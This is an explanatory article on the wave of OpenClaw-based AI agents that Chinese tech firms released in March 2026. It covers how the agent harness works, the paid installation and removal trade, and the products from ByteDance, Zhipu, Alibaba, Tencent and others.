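# The OpenClaw-based AI agents of China's technology companies, March 2026

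## What OpenClaw is and how it became popular in China

In March 2026 most of China's large technology companies, and several of its AI start-ups, released AI agents based on or modelled on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out tasks by operating other software. Tencent released QClaw, which people could control from the messaging app WeChat. Baidu offered DuClaw through the browser, Alibaba had a phone app called JVS Claw, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ArkClaw. Zhipu and Moonshot AI, which sell access to their own language models, also added agents, as did the phone makers Xiaomi, Honor and Huawei.

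On 6 March, people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Nearly 1,000 came, including students and retirees, Gordon reported in *‘Raise a lobster’* (2026). 钛媒体's *小龙虾，散场了* dates the OpenClaw craze from that day. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises against installing OpenClaw on work devices.

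Chinese users call OpenClaw and agents like it "lobsters", after the program's name and its red logo. "Raising a lobster" (养龙虾, *yǎng lóngxiā*) means downloading such an agent, setting it up and training it to fit one's habits. 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026) notes that outsiders who heard the phrase thought of fish farming.

### One request, step by step

Gordon calls OpenClaw an "agentic harness", the industry's term. It supplies instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to other software, and a store of notes. It contains no language model, so the user chooses a company's model to use with it. For example, someone who has installed OpenClaw on a laptop and linked it to a chat app and a mailbox can ask it in the chat to summarise that day's email.

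A background process called the Gateway receives the message. It converts the text to the same format for every chat app and passes it to the right session, the stored record of one continuing conversation, according to TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?* Each session handles one run at a time so that two runs don't use the same tools or write to the same history at once, according to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation.

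OpenClaw next puts together everything the model will read: the program's standing instructions, a list of the available skills, certain files from the agent's working folder, the conversation so far and the new message. It sends this to the model, which usually runs on the servers of a model vendor such as Zhipu or MiniMax. Vendors mostly bill by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. In English a token is about four characters.

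The model can only return text, so to read a mailbox it must return a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for OpenClaw to run a certain tool with certain settings. The first call might be a command that lists the messages received since midnight. OpenClaw runs the command on the laptop, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. If the result holds only senders and subject lines, the model may return another call to fetch the full text of the messages that look important. This repeats until the model returns a finished summary and no further call. OpenClaw then posts the summary in the chat where the request began and saves the exchange to disk.

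A summary of one day's mail might take a few rounds. Longer jobs take many more, and the default time limit for a single run is 48 hours.

### Skills, stored memory and scheduled runs

An OpenClaw skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do one kind of task. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, every folder holds a text file with a name, a short description and the instructions. Some skills come with the program, users can write others, and a public registry called ClawHub offers more for download. When a session starts, OpenClaw leaves out any skill whose requirements the computer does not meet, such as one that needs a program the user has not installed. It gives the model only the name, description and location of each remaining skill, so that the full instructions do not take up space in every request. Each entry in this list adds about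 24 tokens plus the length of those three items.

Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next. It consists of text files in the agent's working folder, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* says there is "no hidden state" beyond them. One file holds lasting facts and decisions, while daily notes hold the running detail. If the user replies to the email summary with "remember to leave out newsletters", the agent writes that down, and the next day's summary can follow it. Long conversations eventually exceed what a model can read at once, so OpenClaw condenses them. It first runs a silent turn in which the agent can save anything important to the files.

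"Raising" a lobster therefore means building up notes and skills from the user's corrections, while the underlying language model does not change. Users can keep these files when they switch to another vendor's model, but deleting them leaves the agent untrained again.

Scheduled runs let the agent start work without a message from the user. By default, OpenClaw runs the model every 30 minutes, which its documentation calls a heartbeat, and the model reads a checklist if the user has written one. The documentation's examples include checking for urgent unread mail every half hour and checking the calendar every two hours. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code that the program discards, so the user sees nothing, but the run still uses tokens. Users can also schedule tasks for exact times, such as an email summary at eight each morning.

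### Why it needs so much access

People wanted OpenClaw because it could do a wide range of tasks, which requires broad access to a user's computer and accounts. To handle email, for example, it needs a login for the mailbox, permission to send messages and permission to save attachments to the disk. According to OpenClaw's security documentation, the assistant can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services and, if the user connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. On an ordinary single-user installation it runs commands without asking for approval first, which the documentation describes as a deliberate choice for convenience. Users can limit which files, programs and networks it can reach by switching on a sandbox, a closed environment that is off by default.

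*OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, goes further and argues that the program needs a computer's root files, its passwords and its browser history and cookies in order to work as designed. This claim is too strong to cover every use, and the company sells protection against such risks. The program's documentation includes a restricted configuration that permits messaging and blocks commands and file tools. But such an agent can do little of what was shown in the demonstrations, so the criticism is fair for OpenClaw as most people imagined it.

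Some of the Chinese products run locally, on the user's own computer or phone, and can reach the files there. Others run on a cloud company's servers, and people use them through a browser or an app. A hosted version keeps the agent away from the files on the user's laptop and continues working when the laptop is shut, which matters for scheduled runs. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* says that people who install the original program need a machine that stays on and some comfort with typing commands.

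### From weekend project to foundation

Steinberger first published the program on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He recalled in *Introducing OpenClaw* that it began as a weekend project, a "WhatsApp Relay". By January it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic. After Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name, he changed it to Moltbot on 27 January 2026, a reference to how lobsters moult as they grow. Three days later he changed it to OpenClaw because Moltbot was not easy to say.

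The project drew a burst of attention around the time it was renamed, partly because of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people watch. On GitHub, where Steinberger publishes the code, it had more than 100,000 stars at the end of January and 145,000 by early February, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 March it had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks. A star is a one-click bookmark, so the number of stars is a better measure of programmers' interest than of use. A fork is a copy that someone else can alter, which is closer to what the Chinese companies were doing.

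In mid-February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete.me, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain open and independent. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would continue to support OpenClaw (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026).

Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) places the Chinese companies' rush directly after this announcement. The order is right, but the announcement is very unlikely to have made the rush possible, because OpenClaw's licence already let anyone copy, change and sell the software. Tencent's cloud division was also preparing a one-click installation by January, according to the timeline in Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026).

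### Why it spread after the Spring Festival

OpenClaw was well known to programmers in several countries by early February. In China it reached a wider public in the weeks after the Spring Festival, the new year holiday in mid-February.

Users give OpenClaw instructions through a messaging app, but the usual choices abroad, WhatsApp and Telegram, do not work in mainland China unless users bypass the internet filters. Feishu, ByteDance's workplace messaging and document app, supported OpenClaw early, which let Chinese users reach the agent through an app many of them already used at work. Caixin Global reports that Feishu saw a surge of users after the holiday, and that ByteDance was testing a plug-in that would let OpenClaw schedule appointments and edit documents. It is hard to tell how much of the surge came from OpenClaw, since people were also returning to work in those weeks.

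The low price of Chinese models also helped make OpenClaw popular. Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu had all updated their models early in the year, and these were good enough to run an agent at a fraction of the price of foreign models. Yang Fangxian, the founder of 53AI, put the cost of two OpenClaw tasks at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with an overseas one. This is a single comparison, and the gap would vary with the models and the tasks. But at such low prices, beginners could afford to make mistakes and try again.

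Most of what they were trying to copy came from social media. Demonstrations and tutorials spread there within weeks, and Global Voices writes that with them came the promise that ordinary people could now have agents to handle their work and grow their businesses. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes students and retirees who hoped to turn what they knew into apps or one-person companies. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing, was training his OpenClaw agent to organise his knowledge of the industry, which he hoped it would do better than chatbots such as DeepSeek.

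People also feared being left behind. 陈 and 可 wrote in *AI界卷起“养龙虾”风暴！免费装、小米也“造虾”，大厂参与的逻辑是什么？* (2026) that "Have you raised a lobster?" had become a greeting in AI circles, and that people felt anyone who had not was dropping out of the conversation. Ruwitch, in *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (2026), described a Saturday night at a rooftop bar in Beijing with standing room only, where the guests had brought laptops. Jan Wuppermann of the IT company NTT Data told Gordon that he often met a less anxious attitude among Chinese friends: "It's there anyway, I may as well use it."

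Reporters went where the crowds were, so their accounts don't show how interested everyone else was. By September, analysts were arguing that the Chinese public's excitement may have been overstated, as Semafor's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reported. In the spring, though, the companies had good reason to treat it as real. NetEase's subsidiary Youdao had already released a desktop agent named LobsterAI in February, according to ChinaTechNews' *NetEase Capitalizes on Tencent AI Shutdown as Chinese Desktop Agent Competition Intensifies* (2026), and in March companies released new products within days of one another.

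### Chronology, January to March 2026

- 27–30 January: Steinberger renames Clawdbot to Moltbot, then to OpenClaw.
- February: NetEase's Youdao releases LobsterAI.
- 14 February: Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI and that a foundation will take over OpenClaw.
- 6 March: Nearly 1,000 people queue at Tencent's headquarters for help with installation; Xiaomi begins a limited test of its phone agent, miclaw.
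- 10–11 March: Honor announces its Lobster Universe platform, and Huawei its assistant Xiaoyi Claw.
- 11 March: Bloomberg reports the warning to government agencies and state-owned enterprises.
- 22 March: Baidu launches DuMate, a local version for companies, according to the news feed DoNews' *openclaw*.
- 24 March: An OpenClaw update disables many plug-ins, including the one that links it to WeChat, DoNews reports.

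## Paid installers and versions that need no setup

OpenClaw is free, but in early March many people in China paid a stranger several hundred yuan to install it for them. Installation involved typing commands and opening accounts with several companies. Within days Tencent and Baidu were installing it for free, and the products that followed needed much less setup or none.

### Installing OpenClaw by hand

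A guide by a Chinese maker of wireless modules, Quectel's *OpenClaw Deployment*, covers the whole procedure on a Linux computer, for a user who wants to run the agent on Alibaba's Qwen models and talk to it through Feishu:

1. Install Node.js, a free program that runs software written in JavaScript. OpenClaw needs version 22 or later.
2. Install OpenClaw by typing a command in a terminal, the window in which a computer accepts text commands. This takes 5 to 10 minutes, depending on the connection.
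3. Run the setup wizard, which also makes the Gateway start in the background. Choose a model vendor and log in to an account there. Some vendors issue a key instead, a long password that lets a program use the account and run up charges on it.
4. Add the Feishu plug-in. Then go to Feishu's website for developers, create an app of the kind meant for a company's internal use, turn on its bot function, and copy its ID and secret code into OpenClaw with more typed commands.
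5. Give the app five permissions, such as reading direct messages and sending messages as the bot, and subscribe it to notices of new messages.
6. Publish the app and wait for approval. The first message to the bot then produces a pairing code, which the user types into the terminal.

OpenClaw's documentation offered a single command for the first half of the setup, which installed Node.js if it was missing, installed OpenClaw and opened the wizard. The user still had to get a model account and build the Feishu bot. Windows users also had to decide whether to install OpenClaw directly or inside WSL2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. The documentation called the WSL2 option more stable.

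Beginners could get stuck at almost any of these points, and many mistakes have the same symptom, a bot that doesn't reply. Wang, a 35-year-old content director at one of China's biggest technology companies, struggled with registration, payment and the Gateway before the program ran on his desktop computer. Nearly all Chinese users had such problems, according to Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*. Programmers liked choosing the model, plug-ins and chat app themselves. For a newcomer, each choice was one more setting to understand, as 爱范儿 wrote in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026).

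The Chinese business outlet 36Kr asked several users how long installation had taken them, and KrASIA published the answers in English. Xu Feng, who had ten years' experience in software design, took nearly two days, while Liu Xi, who worked in family education, took a few minutes. The two times are not directly comparable, because Xu had started about a month earlier, when the process was harder, and had built a more advanced setup. Still, installation had clearly become much easier.

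Getting OpenClaw to do anything useful took longer than installing it. Users described their first days as "30 minutes to install, one or two days to debug", and early users reported crashes and sudden restarts. One person paid 800 yuan ($116) for a home visit that was supposed to include common skills, but none of them worked because the installer had not entered the keys and logins they needed. Steinberger described OpenClaw as a hobby project unsuited to non-technical users.

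### What installers charged and earned

Installers advertised on Xiaohongshu, a social network, and on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Remote installation, in which the seller controls the customer's computer over the internet, cost between 50 and 300 yuan ($7 to $40) on e-commerce platforms, according to *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (Cheng Yu, 2026). An in-person visit usually cost about 500 yuan. Some sellers charged 1,000 yuan for a session with a tutorial and troubleshooting, and KrASIA found that setting up a single skill could cost up to 2,000 yuan more.

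The service customers received varied. One user in Beijing paid 499 yuan for a visit in which the installer linked OpenClaw to Feishu and GitHub, with a month of tokens included. That was better value than the 800-yuan visit with the broken skills, though how good a deal it was depends on how many tokens the installer had bought.

Some installers were engineers, such as Feng Qingyang in Beijing, whom MIT Technology Review wrote about. The man who did the 499-yuan job had worked in internet operations and had no technical background. He started offering the service after seeing other people's advertisements and was getting several orders a day, mostly from people in film, media, finance and technology, according to City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (2026). A-Cong, a technology entrepreneur in Hangzhou, told 36Kr that three clients,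 none with a technical background, had hired him within two days.

The $36,000 in the City News Service headline comes from one user, who said they had made 260,000 yuan within days by installing OpenClaw. City News Service took the claim from a newspaper, the Metropolis Daily, and cited no order records. At 500 yuan a visit, earning 260,000 yuan would take 520 visits. At Tencent's free event on 6 March, nearly 30 people needed a whole day to complete about that many installations, and the customers came to them. One person travelling between homes could not have done it in a few days. A seller with a team, or one who also charged for courses and skills, might have earned that much. It is much more believable that an ordinary installer completed several orders a day at about 500 yuan each.

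Other people made money from the same inexperience without installing anything. Da Tan, who runs a paid online community and went to several OpenClaw events in Shenzhen, said the people on stage were selling 99-yuan "training camps", promoting their own AI companies, or selling computers for running OpenClaw that would supposedly pay for themselves within six months. He estimated that at least 30% of attendees at two of the conferences were people he recognized from the cryptocurrency business. Entry to some events cost 200 to 500 yuan.

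Customers also had to trust the installer, who handled their model key and might see their email and files. Sun Linjun, chief executive of the software company Intelligence Indeed, advised customers to stay at the computer and watch what the installer did, especially when the installer worked remotely.

### Free installation at Tencent and Baidu

Tencent first planned its 6 March event for its own staff. Cheng Zi's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition* includes the account that Zhong Yucheng, who runs the company's lightweight cloud business, gave reporters on 12 March. On 1 March his division offered employees several hundred vouchers for a free trial of OpenClaw, which were gone in less than 20 seconds. Colleagues then kept asking how to install the program, so the team planned a session on the plaza outside the headquarters. Someone suggested letting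 the public in. Two days before the event the team posted a short video, which went viral.

The team had recruited ten volunteers and trained them for an hour or two. It raised the number to twenty after seeing how popular the video was, and called in nearly ten more people on the day. The queue began at nine, and by eleven people had taken hundreds of numbered slots, according to *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products* (Sun, 2026). The volunteers had expected to spend five minutes on each person but needed 20 to 30, because they had to explain the program as well as fix problems. They completed more than 500 installations. Nearly 1,000 people came, so a large share probably left without one.

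Zhong said the team had not thought far enough ahead to use the day as marketing. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Offer Free OpenClaw Installations to Boost Cloud Services* (2026) described the free installations and tutorials from Tencent, ByteDance and others as an effort to win cloud customers. Both accounts can be true. The team may well have improvised the event, but its division rents out servers, and anyone who needs an OpenClaw agent to run day and night has a good reason to rent one.

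Other companies did the same within days. A news photograph published with Gordon's article shows people queuing with their laptops at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing on 11 March. Three days later, at a conference in Shenzhen's Longgang district, engineers from Moonshot AI installed OpenClaw for free and gave out trial access to the company's own version, Kimi Claw.

Free events were a limited threat to installers elsewhere because they served only people who could attend. Products that came ready to use were a much bigger threat. Da Tan knew of a company that had spent more than 10,000 yuan to have OpenClaw installed for five or six employees and connected to Feishu. Less than half a month later, Feishu offered OpenClaw "digital employees" in a live stream for 9.9 yuan ($1.40). That price was probably promotional and may not have covered the same work, but an independent installer could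 not come close to matching it.

### Four ways to avoid the setup

The companies' products took four technical forms, and each removed a different part of the manual procedure.

| Form and example | What the company sets up | What the user still does | Where the data sits | Who pays for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-click local installer (Tencent's QClaw) | The agent program, a Chinese model and a link to a chat app, in one package | Downloads it, links a chat account, allows access to files | Files stay on the user's computer; text for the model goes to the vendor's servers | The user, beyond anything the company gives away |
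| Ready-made cloud server (Tencent Cloud's Lighthouse) | A rented server with OpenClaw on it | Rents the server, chooses a model, connects a chat app | On the rented server; text for the model goes to the vendor | The user, on top of the rent |
| Browser service (Baidu's DuClaw) | The server, OpenClaw and the model | Logs in, and supplies any files or accounts a task needs | On the company's servers | The company, which can recover the cost in its fee |
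| Agent built into a phone (Xiaomi's miclaw) | The agent, the model and links to the phone's own apps | Switches it on and grants permissions | On the phone; text for the model may go to the maker's servers | The phone maker, unless it charges owners |

The local installer is closest to the original program. Its main addition is a ready-to-use Chinese model, which spares people the registration and payment that delayed Wang. Nikkei Asia wrote that the Chinese versions process data either on servers in China or locally, and that this should address many of the government's concerns about data security. With a local installer, the files stay on the laptop, but the text the model processes still goes to the vendor unless the model also runs on the laptop.

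A user who runs OpenClaw on a cloud server pays for both the server and the model's tokens. An employee of Tencent Cloud told Caixin Global that the company provides the cloud environment, entry points and tools, while model vendors supply the tokens. The user does not have to install Node.js and OpenClaw, but Zhong said that putting OpenClaw in the cloud was more complicated than installing it locally, and that the event on the plaza was originally planned because users needed some explanation. Lighthouse is a product for developers, and this form suits them best.

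Baidu's browser service removes all six steps in Quectel's guide. Alibaba's JVS Claw does much the same through a phone app for people who cannot write code. But these services require users to upload any documents the agent needs or connect the accounts where they are stored, so they are no use to someone who wants OpenClaw to tidy up a hard disk.

A phone maker controls the operating system, so it can build in access that other companies would have to ask for. Xiaomi's miclaw, which runs on the company's own MiMo model, had more than 50 functions in its limited test, including managing messages and calendar events and searching the internet. That is a lot for a phone assistant, but miclaw is limited to those functions, while OpenClaw on a computer can run any command.

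The makers of OpenClaw took longer to simplify their own program. They released an installer app for Windows in June and one for macOS in September, so that users no longer needed the terminal, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Improves User Onboarding* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) reports that easier installation was also one of the two original aims of OpenClaw 2.0, the large update of 31 August. The new setup looks for subscriptions, keys and models that the user already has. By then the Chinese companies had been selling ready-made versions for months, and the procedure that people had paid 500 yuan to avoid was mostly obsolete.

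### From installation to removal

By 10 March, four days after the queue at Tencent, sellers were offering to uninstall OpenClaw for 299 yuan ($43). KrASIA found that some of them had previously advertised installation and charged the same for a visit as before. Others asked for 100 to 500 yuan. Chinese internet users joked that the sellers had "eaten the crayfish twice", according to City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026). The customers were worried about high token bills and about security, after two Chinese authorities had issued alerts.

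Removal is free and takes one command, `openclaw uninstall`, but someone who had paid for installation might never have opened a terminal. Deleting only the command-line program can leave the Gateway running in the background, and OpenClaw's documentation has separate instructions for this case. A free skill also lets the agent remove itself when the user asks in the chat. Its description, ClawHub's *OpenClaw Uninstall Guide*, tells users that they don't need a paid service.

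The removal business drew a lot of press coverage, but the only sales figure from it is small. *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* (Cao and Jiang) reports that "uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu on 12 March, and that one Shanghai seller who charged 299 yuan had completed more than 10 transactions. A dozen jobs would have brought in about 3,600 yuan. Other large cities had similar sellers, and some customers probably paid outside the platform, but this is still weak evidence that users abandoned OpenClaw in large numbers. Some of those who removed it may have moved to a Chinese version. Global Voices reported that the official warnings led many users to switch to Chinese versions because they thought them safer.

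### How much demand was there?

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argued in the Taipei Times that the queues and installation advertisements were evidence that OpenClaw was still a tool for technical people and that others needed help to use it. She did not consider them proof of seamless consumer demand.

Tencent's figures support her. If each installation had taken the planned five minutes, 30 volunteers could have served 500 people in about an hour and a half. The volunteers needed all day because the program was hard to set up and explain, so the length of the queue partly reflected that difficulty. People would not have queued for an app they could install at home, even if they wanted it just as much.

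Curiosity about agents had clearly spread well beyond programmers. Zhong estimated that about 80% of the crowd at Tencent had no technical background, and they spent part of a working Friday getting a program most of them could not have installed alone. Others paid 500 yuan to have it installed, though nobody counted how many people paid an installer.

People who queued for installation or paid for an installer's visit did not necessarily go on to use OpenClaw. A-Li, an administrative employee at a state-owned enterprise, had a programmer friend install it. Three days later she had not used it, because she could not think of anything for it to do.

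## Agents from ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu and other firms

Most of the Chinese agents appeared within about three weeks in March, and many had "Claw" or "lobster" in their names. The names don't reliably indicate what software an agent uses. ByteDance's ArkClaw runs OpenClaw's code on ByteDance's servers. Alibaba's CoPaw follows the same idea, but its developers wrote it separately in another programming language. Alibaba's QoderWork, in testing since January, grew out of a tool for programmers.

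A product that runs OpenClaw's code can inherit its bugs, and OpenClaw's updates can disrupt it, such as the 24 March update, which disabled many plug-ins. A separate program has its own bugs, and a warning about a flaw in OpenClaw may not apply to it.

The table covers the main releases from the Spring Festival to the end of March, along with CoPaw, which Alibaba announced just before the holiday. A dash means the default model is unclear.

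| Company | Product | Date (2026) | Form | Default model | Relation to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetEase Youdao | LobsterAI | February | Local | – | Unclear |
| Alibaba | CoPaw | Announced 14 February; version 1.0 on 30 March | Local or hosted | None; the user chooses | Separate program; later versions accept OpenClaw skills |
| Alibaba | QoderWork | 3 March (by invitation from 30 January) | Local | A standard and a flagship tier | Separate program |
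| Xiaomi | miclaw | 6 March, limited test | Built into the phone | Xiaomi's MiMo | Probably separate |
| ByteDance | ArkClaw | 9 March | Hosted | Doubao | Runs OpenClaw |
| Tencent | WorkBuddy | 9 March | Desktop app | – | Compatible with OpenClaw |
| Tencent | QClaw | In testing by 10 March | Local | – | Runs OpenClaw |
| Zhipu | AutoClaw | 10 March | Local | Pony-Alpha-2 | Runs OpenClaw |
| Honor | Lobster Universe | 10 March | Platform for phones, tablets and PCs | Honor's own | Unclear |
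| Huawei | Xiaoyi Claw | 11 March | Assistant across devices | Huawei's own | Unclear |
| Baidu | DuClaw | 11 March | Hosted | Choice of four Chinese families | Runs OpenClaw |
| Baidu | OpenClaw app for Android | 11 March | Phone app | – | Gives access to OpenClaw |
| Alibaba | JVS Claw | 12–13 March; open to all on 25 March | Hosted, used through an app | – | Runs OpenClaw, with changes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi Claw | By 14 March | – | Kimi | Probably runs OpenClaw |
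| Alibaba | Wukong | 17 March | Workplace platform | Several | Probably separate |
| ByteDance | Feishu Aily (update) | 19 March | Inside Feishu | – | Probably separate |
| Baidu | DuMate | 22 March | Local | – | Unclear |

For several products, the last column is based on the companies' own documents. Qoder, the Alibaba brand behind QoderWork, describes the program as an extension of its coding agent to everyday work. CoPaw's developers published a point-by-point comparison with OpenClaw after renaming their program QwenPaw. According to AgentScope's *QwenPaw vs OpenClaw*, the program uses Python where OpenClaw uses TypeScript, and it has its own agent framework and memory system. It can import skills from ClawHub. An Alibaba Cloud announcement published by Deutsche Börse, *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, describes the company edition of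 JVS Claw as "Built on the OpenClaw framework". Tencent's *OpenClaw and QClaw* (2026) calls QClaw a commercial product and OpenClaw an open-source framework, while The Information (2026) calls QClaw "an OpenClaw-based agent".

The evidence that the phone makers' agents are based on OpenClaw is weaker. Caixin reported that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, called miclaw a "mobile lobster", but this compares it to OpenClaw without showing that it uses OpenClaw's code. Miclaw works inside the phone's operating system with Xiaomi's own model, so it is more likely to be a separate program. Huawei's use of "Claw" is even weaker evidence, since by 11 March the word was good advertising for any agent.

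### Why the counts differ

Zhang's *Zhipu, ByteDance, Other Chinese Internet Giants Launch OpenClaw Versions* lists thirteen companies that had versions of OpenClaw by 10 March: Zhipu, ByteDance, Baidu, Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com, Huawei, Meituan, Youdao, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and 360 Security Technology. Samer's *ByteDance Launches ArkClaw* gives the number as twelve in a single week.

Such counts depend on what qualifies as a version. Zhang cited Baidu for a guided four-step installation on its cloud, and Alibaba for a one-click installation and a platform for running agents. These services made OpenClaw easier to get but were not new agents. The list also included Xiaomi, whose product was in limited testing. Huawei was on it a day before introducing Xiaoyi Claw, presumably because of some other service. Honor was missing, although it announced Lobster Universe that same day.

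By the end of March, five companies had an agent that clearly ran OpenClaw's code: ByteDance, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Moonshot AI was probably a sixth. The larger counts are better evidence of how many companies wanted a connection with OpenClaw.

### ByteDance's ArkClaw

ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, launched ArkClaw on 9 March as a hosted version of OpenClaw used through the browser. According to CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026), customers could choose among ByteDance's Doubao models, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and MiniMax's models. ArkClaw also worked with OpenClaw's official Feishu plug-in, so the agent could manage calendars and documents there without the user repeatedly setting permissions, which removed much of the slowest part of a manual installation.

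Claw Times reported that Li Guodong, ArkClaw's chief architect, compared the product to cloud services for MySQL, a database program. Anyone can run MySQL for free, but many businesses pay a cloud company to keep it running. The comparison fits because ArkClaw's customers were paying for servers, maintenance and a supply of tokens. Li added that agents still accounted for a single-digit percentage of total token use, though the share was growing.

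At first, Volcano Engine gave early access to subscribers to its Coding Plan, a package for programmers. Those on the Pro tier got ArkClaw free for as long as they subscribed. The company later withdrew this offer in a notice titled Volcengine's *Coding Plan Pro 套餐赠送 ArkClaw 活动下线公告*. (Volcengine is another spelling of the division's name.)

Samer gives a price of 9.9 yuan a month and criticises two of the terms: customers could not use Claude, GPT or Gemini, and ByteDance deleted their data within 24 hours if the subscription lapsed. His article first appeared on a rival hosting service's website, so he had a reason to look for faults, but his list of models matches CnTechPost's. If he is also right about deletion, a customer who missed a payment could lose the notes and skills that make up a trained lobster. Someone running OpenClaw on a laptop would still have them on disk.

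On 2 April, Volcano Engine announced that it was sponsoring OpenClaw, as OpenAI, Baidu and Tencent already did. It also planned to help build a mirror of the skill registry ClawHub for users in China. The registry had more than 43,000 skills by then, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Volcengine Powers AI Growth with OpenClaw Partnership* (2026).

By this time ByteDance had a second agent, Aily, which Feishu updated on 19 March. Feishu said Aily could do much the same as OpenClaw but suited companies better. *ByteDance's Feishu Updates OpenClaw-Style AI Agent* (Ren, 2026) lists daily reports, message tracking and data reporting among Aily's tasks. The professional version could split up a complicated job and work on several tasks at once, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance expands AI push with Feishu's answer to OpenClaw* (2026).

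One of the two agents came from Volcano Engine, which sells computing and models, mostly to developers and companies, and the other from Feishu, which sells office software. But a company that wanted an agent to write a report in Feishu could now buy one from either business.

### Zhipu's AutoClaw

Zhipu released AutoClaw, a desktop program for Windows and macOS, on 10 March and billed it as China's first local version of OpenClaw with one-click installation. According to a beginner's guide by Datawhale, users set it up by downloading and opening the program, registering with a Chinese phone number and confirming a security notice. New users received 2,000 credits, so they could try it before paying for a model.

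The program came with more than 50 skills, including web search, image generation and document processing. Datawhale writes that these skills did not need the separate keys that had been missing after the 800-yuan home visit.

Zhipu also supplied Pony-Alpha-2, a model tuned for OpenClaw, though users could switch to other models, such as DeepSeek. Datawhale says Pony-Alpha-2 makes more reliable tool calls, but gives no test results. Reliability matters because one bad tool call can waste a round or send the whole job in the wrong direction. According to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches AutoClaw for one-click local AI deployment to rival tech giants* (2026), AutoClaw also included Zhipu's own browser-control software, which could carry a task across several web pages.

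Liu Xiao, who headed the Zhipu department responsible for its AutoGLM agent, told Yicai that the installer avoided settings that would expose the program to the public internet. AutoClaw also set rules for the agent's working folders and warned users before important operations. Despite the promise of "one click", Liu described OpenClaw as difficult for people without technical knowledge and said that users needed to improve their skills.

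AutoClaw users did not have to buy model access from Zhipu. In September, Tencent Cloud's help page *AutoClaw* (2026) explained how to run the program on tokens from Tencent's enterprise plan. Zhipu could therefore lose revenue to a competitor, since a person could use its free program every day and pay another company for the model.

### Why Alibaba had so many agents

Alibaba had at least four agents by the end of March, and each came from a team with something different to sell.

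QoderWork came from the makers of Qoder, a coding tool. It runs on the user's computer, where it sorts files, edits Word and Excel documents and fills in web forms. Alibaba began testing it by invitation on 30 January, the day Steinberger chose the name OpenClaw, and opened it to everyone on 3 March. The March release was well timed, but the product itself can't have been a response to that month's craze.

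QoderWork is more restricted than OpenClaw's ordinary installation. According to Qoder, it can access only the folders that the user has authorised and must ask before accessing others. CnTechPost's *Alibaba fully opens desktop AI agent QoderWork to boost workplace productivity* (2026) reported Alibaba's statement at the March launch that the program carried out all operations locally without uploading data to the cloud. Qoder's documentation contradicts the simplest reading of that statement, because text for the model still goes to the model's provider, as with other local versions. For someone worried about a confidential contract, this matters more than where the program runs.

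Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi team announced its agent, CoPaw, on 14 February as a personal assistant that was easier to install. CoPaw has a separate code base from OpenClaw, but GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud announces the release of CoPaw* (2026) describes it as continuing OpenClaw's approach of running an agent on the user's own computer that works through several chat apps and acts on a schedule. CoPaw also uses OpenClaw's name for regular check-ins, "heartbeat".

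CoPaw is free and open-source, and PyPI's *CoPaw* (2026) lists six ways to install it. One puts it on a rented Alibaba Cloud server, which could bring Alibaba paying customers. Another is a desktop app, but in April it was still a test version, and Apple's computers would warn that they could not check it for malicious software. CoPaw can also use a model on the user's own machine, so that no text has to leave it. On 12 April its developers renamed it QwenPaw to show a closer connection with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. They later offered small models of their own for it, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

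JVS Claw was the Alibaba product closest to OpenClaw. It came from Alibaba Cloud's Wuying team, whose main business is cloud desktops, which run in a data centre and appear on the customer's screen. The app reached phone app stores on 12 March, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba launches JVS Claw mobile app to capture China's agentic AI market* (2026), while Caixin dates the launch to 13 March. During the closed test, each user could create one agent and received 8,000 credits that expired after 14 days.

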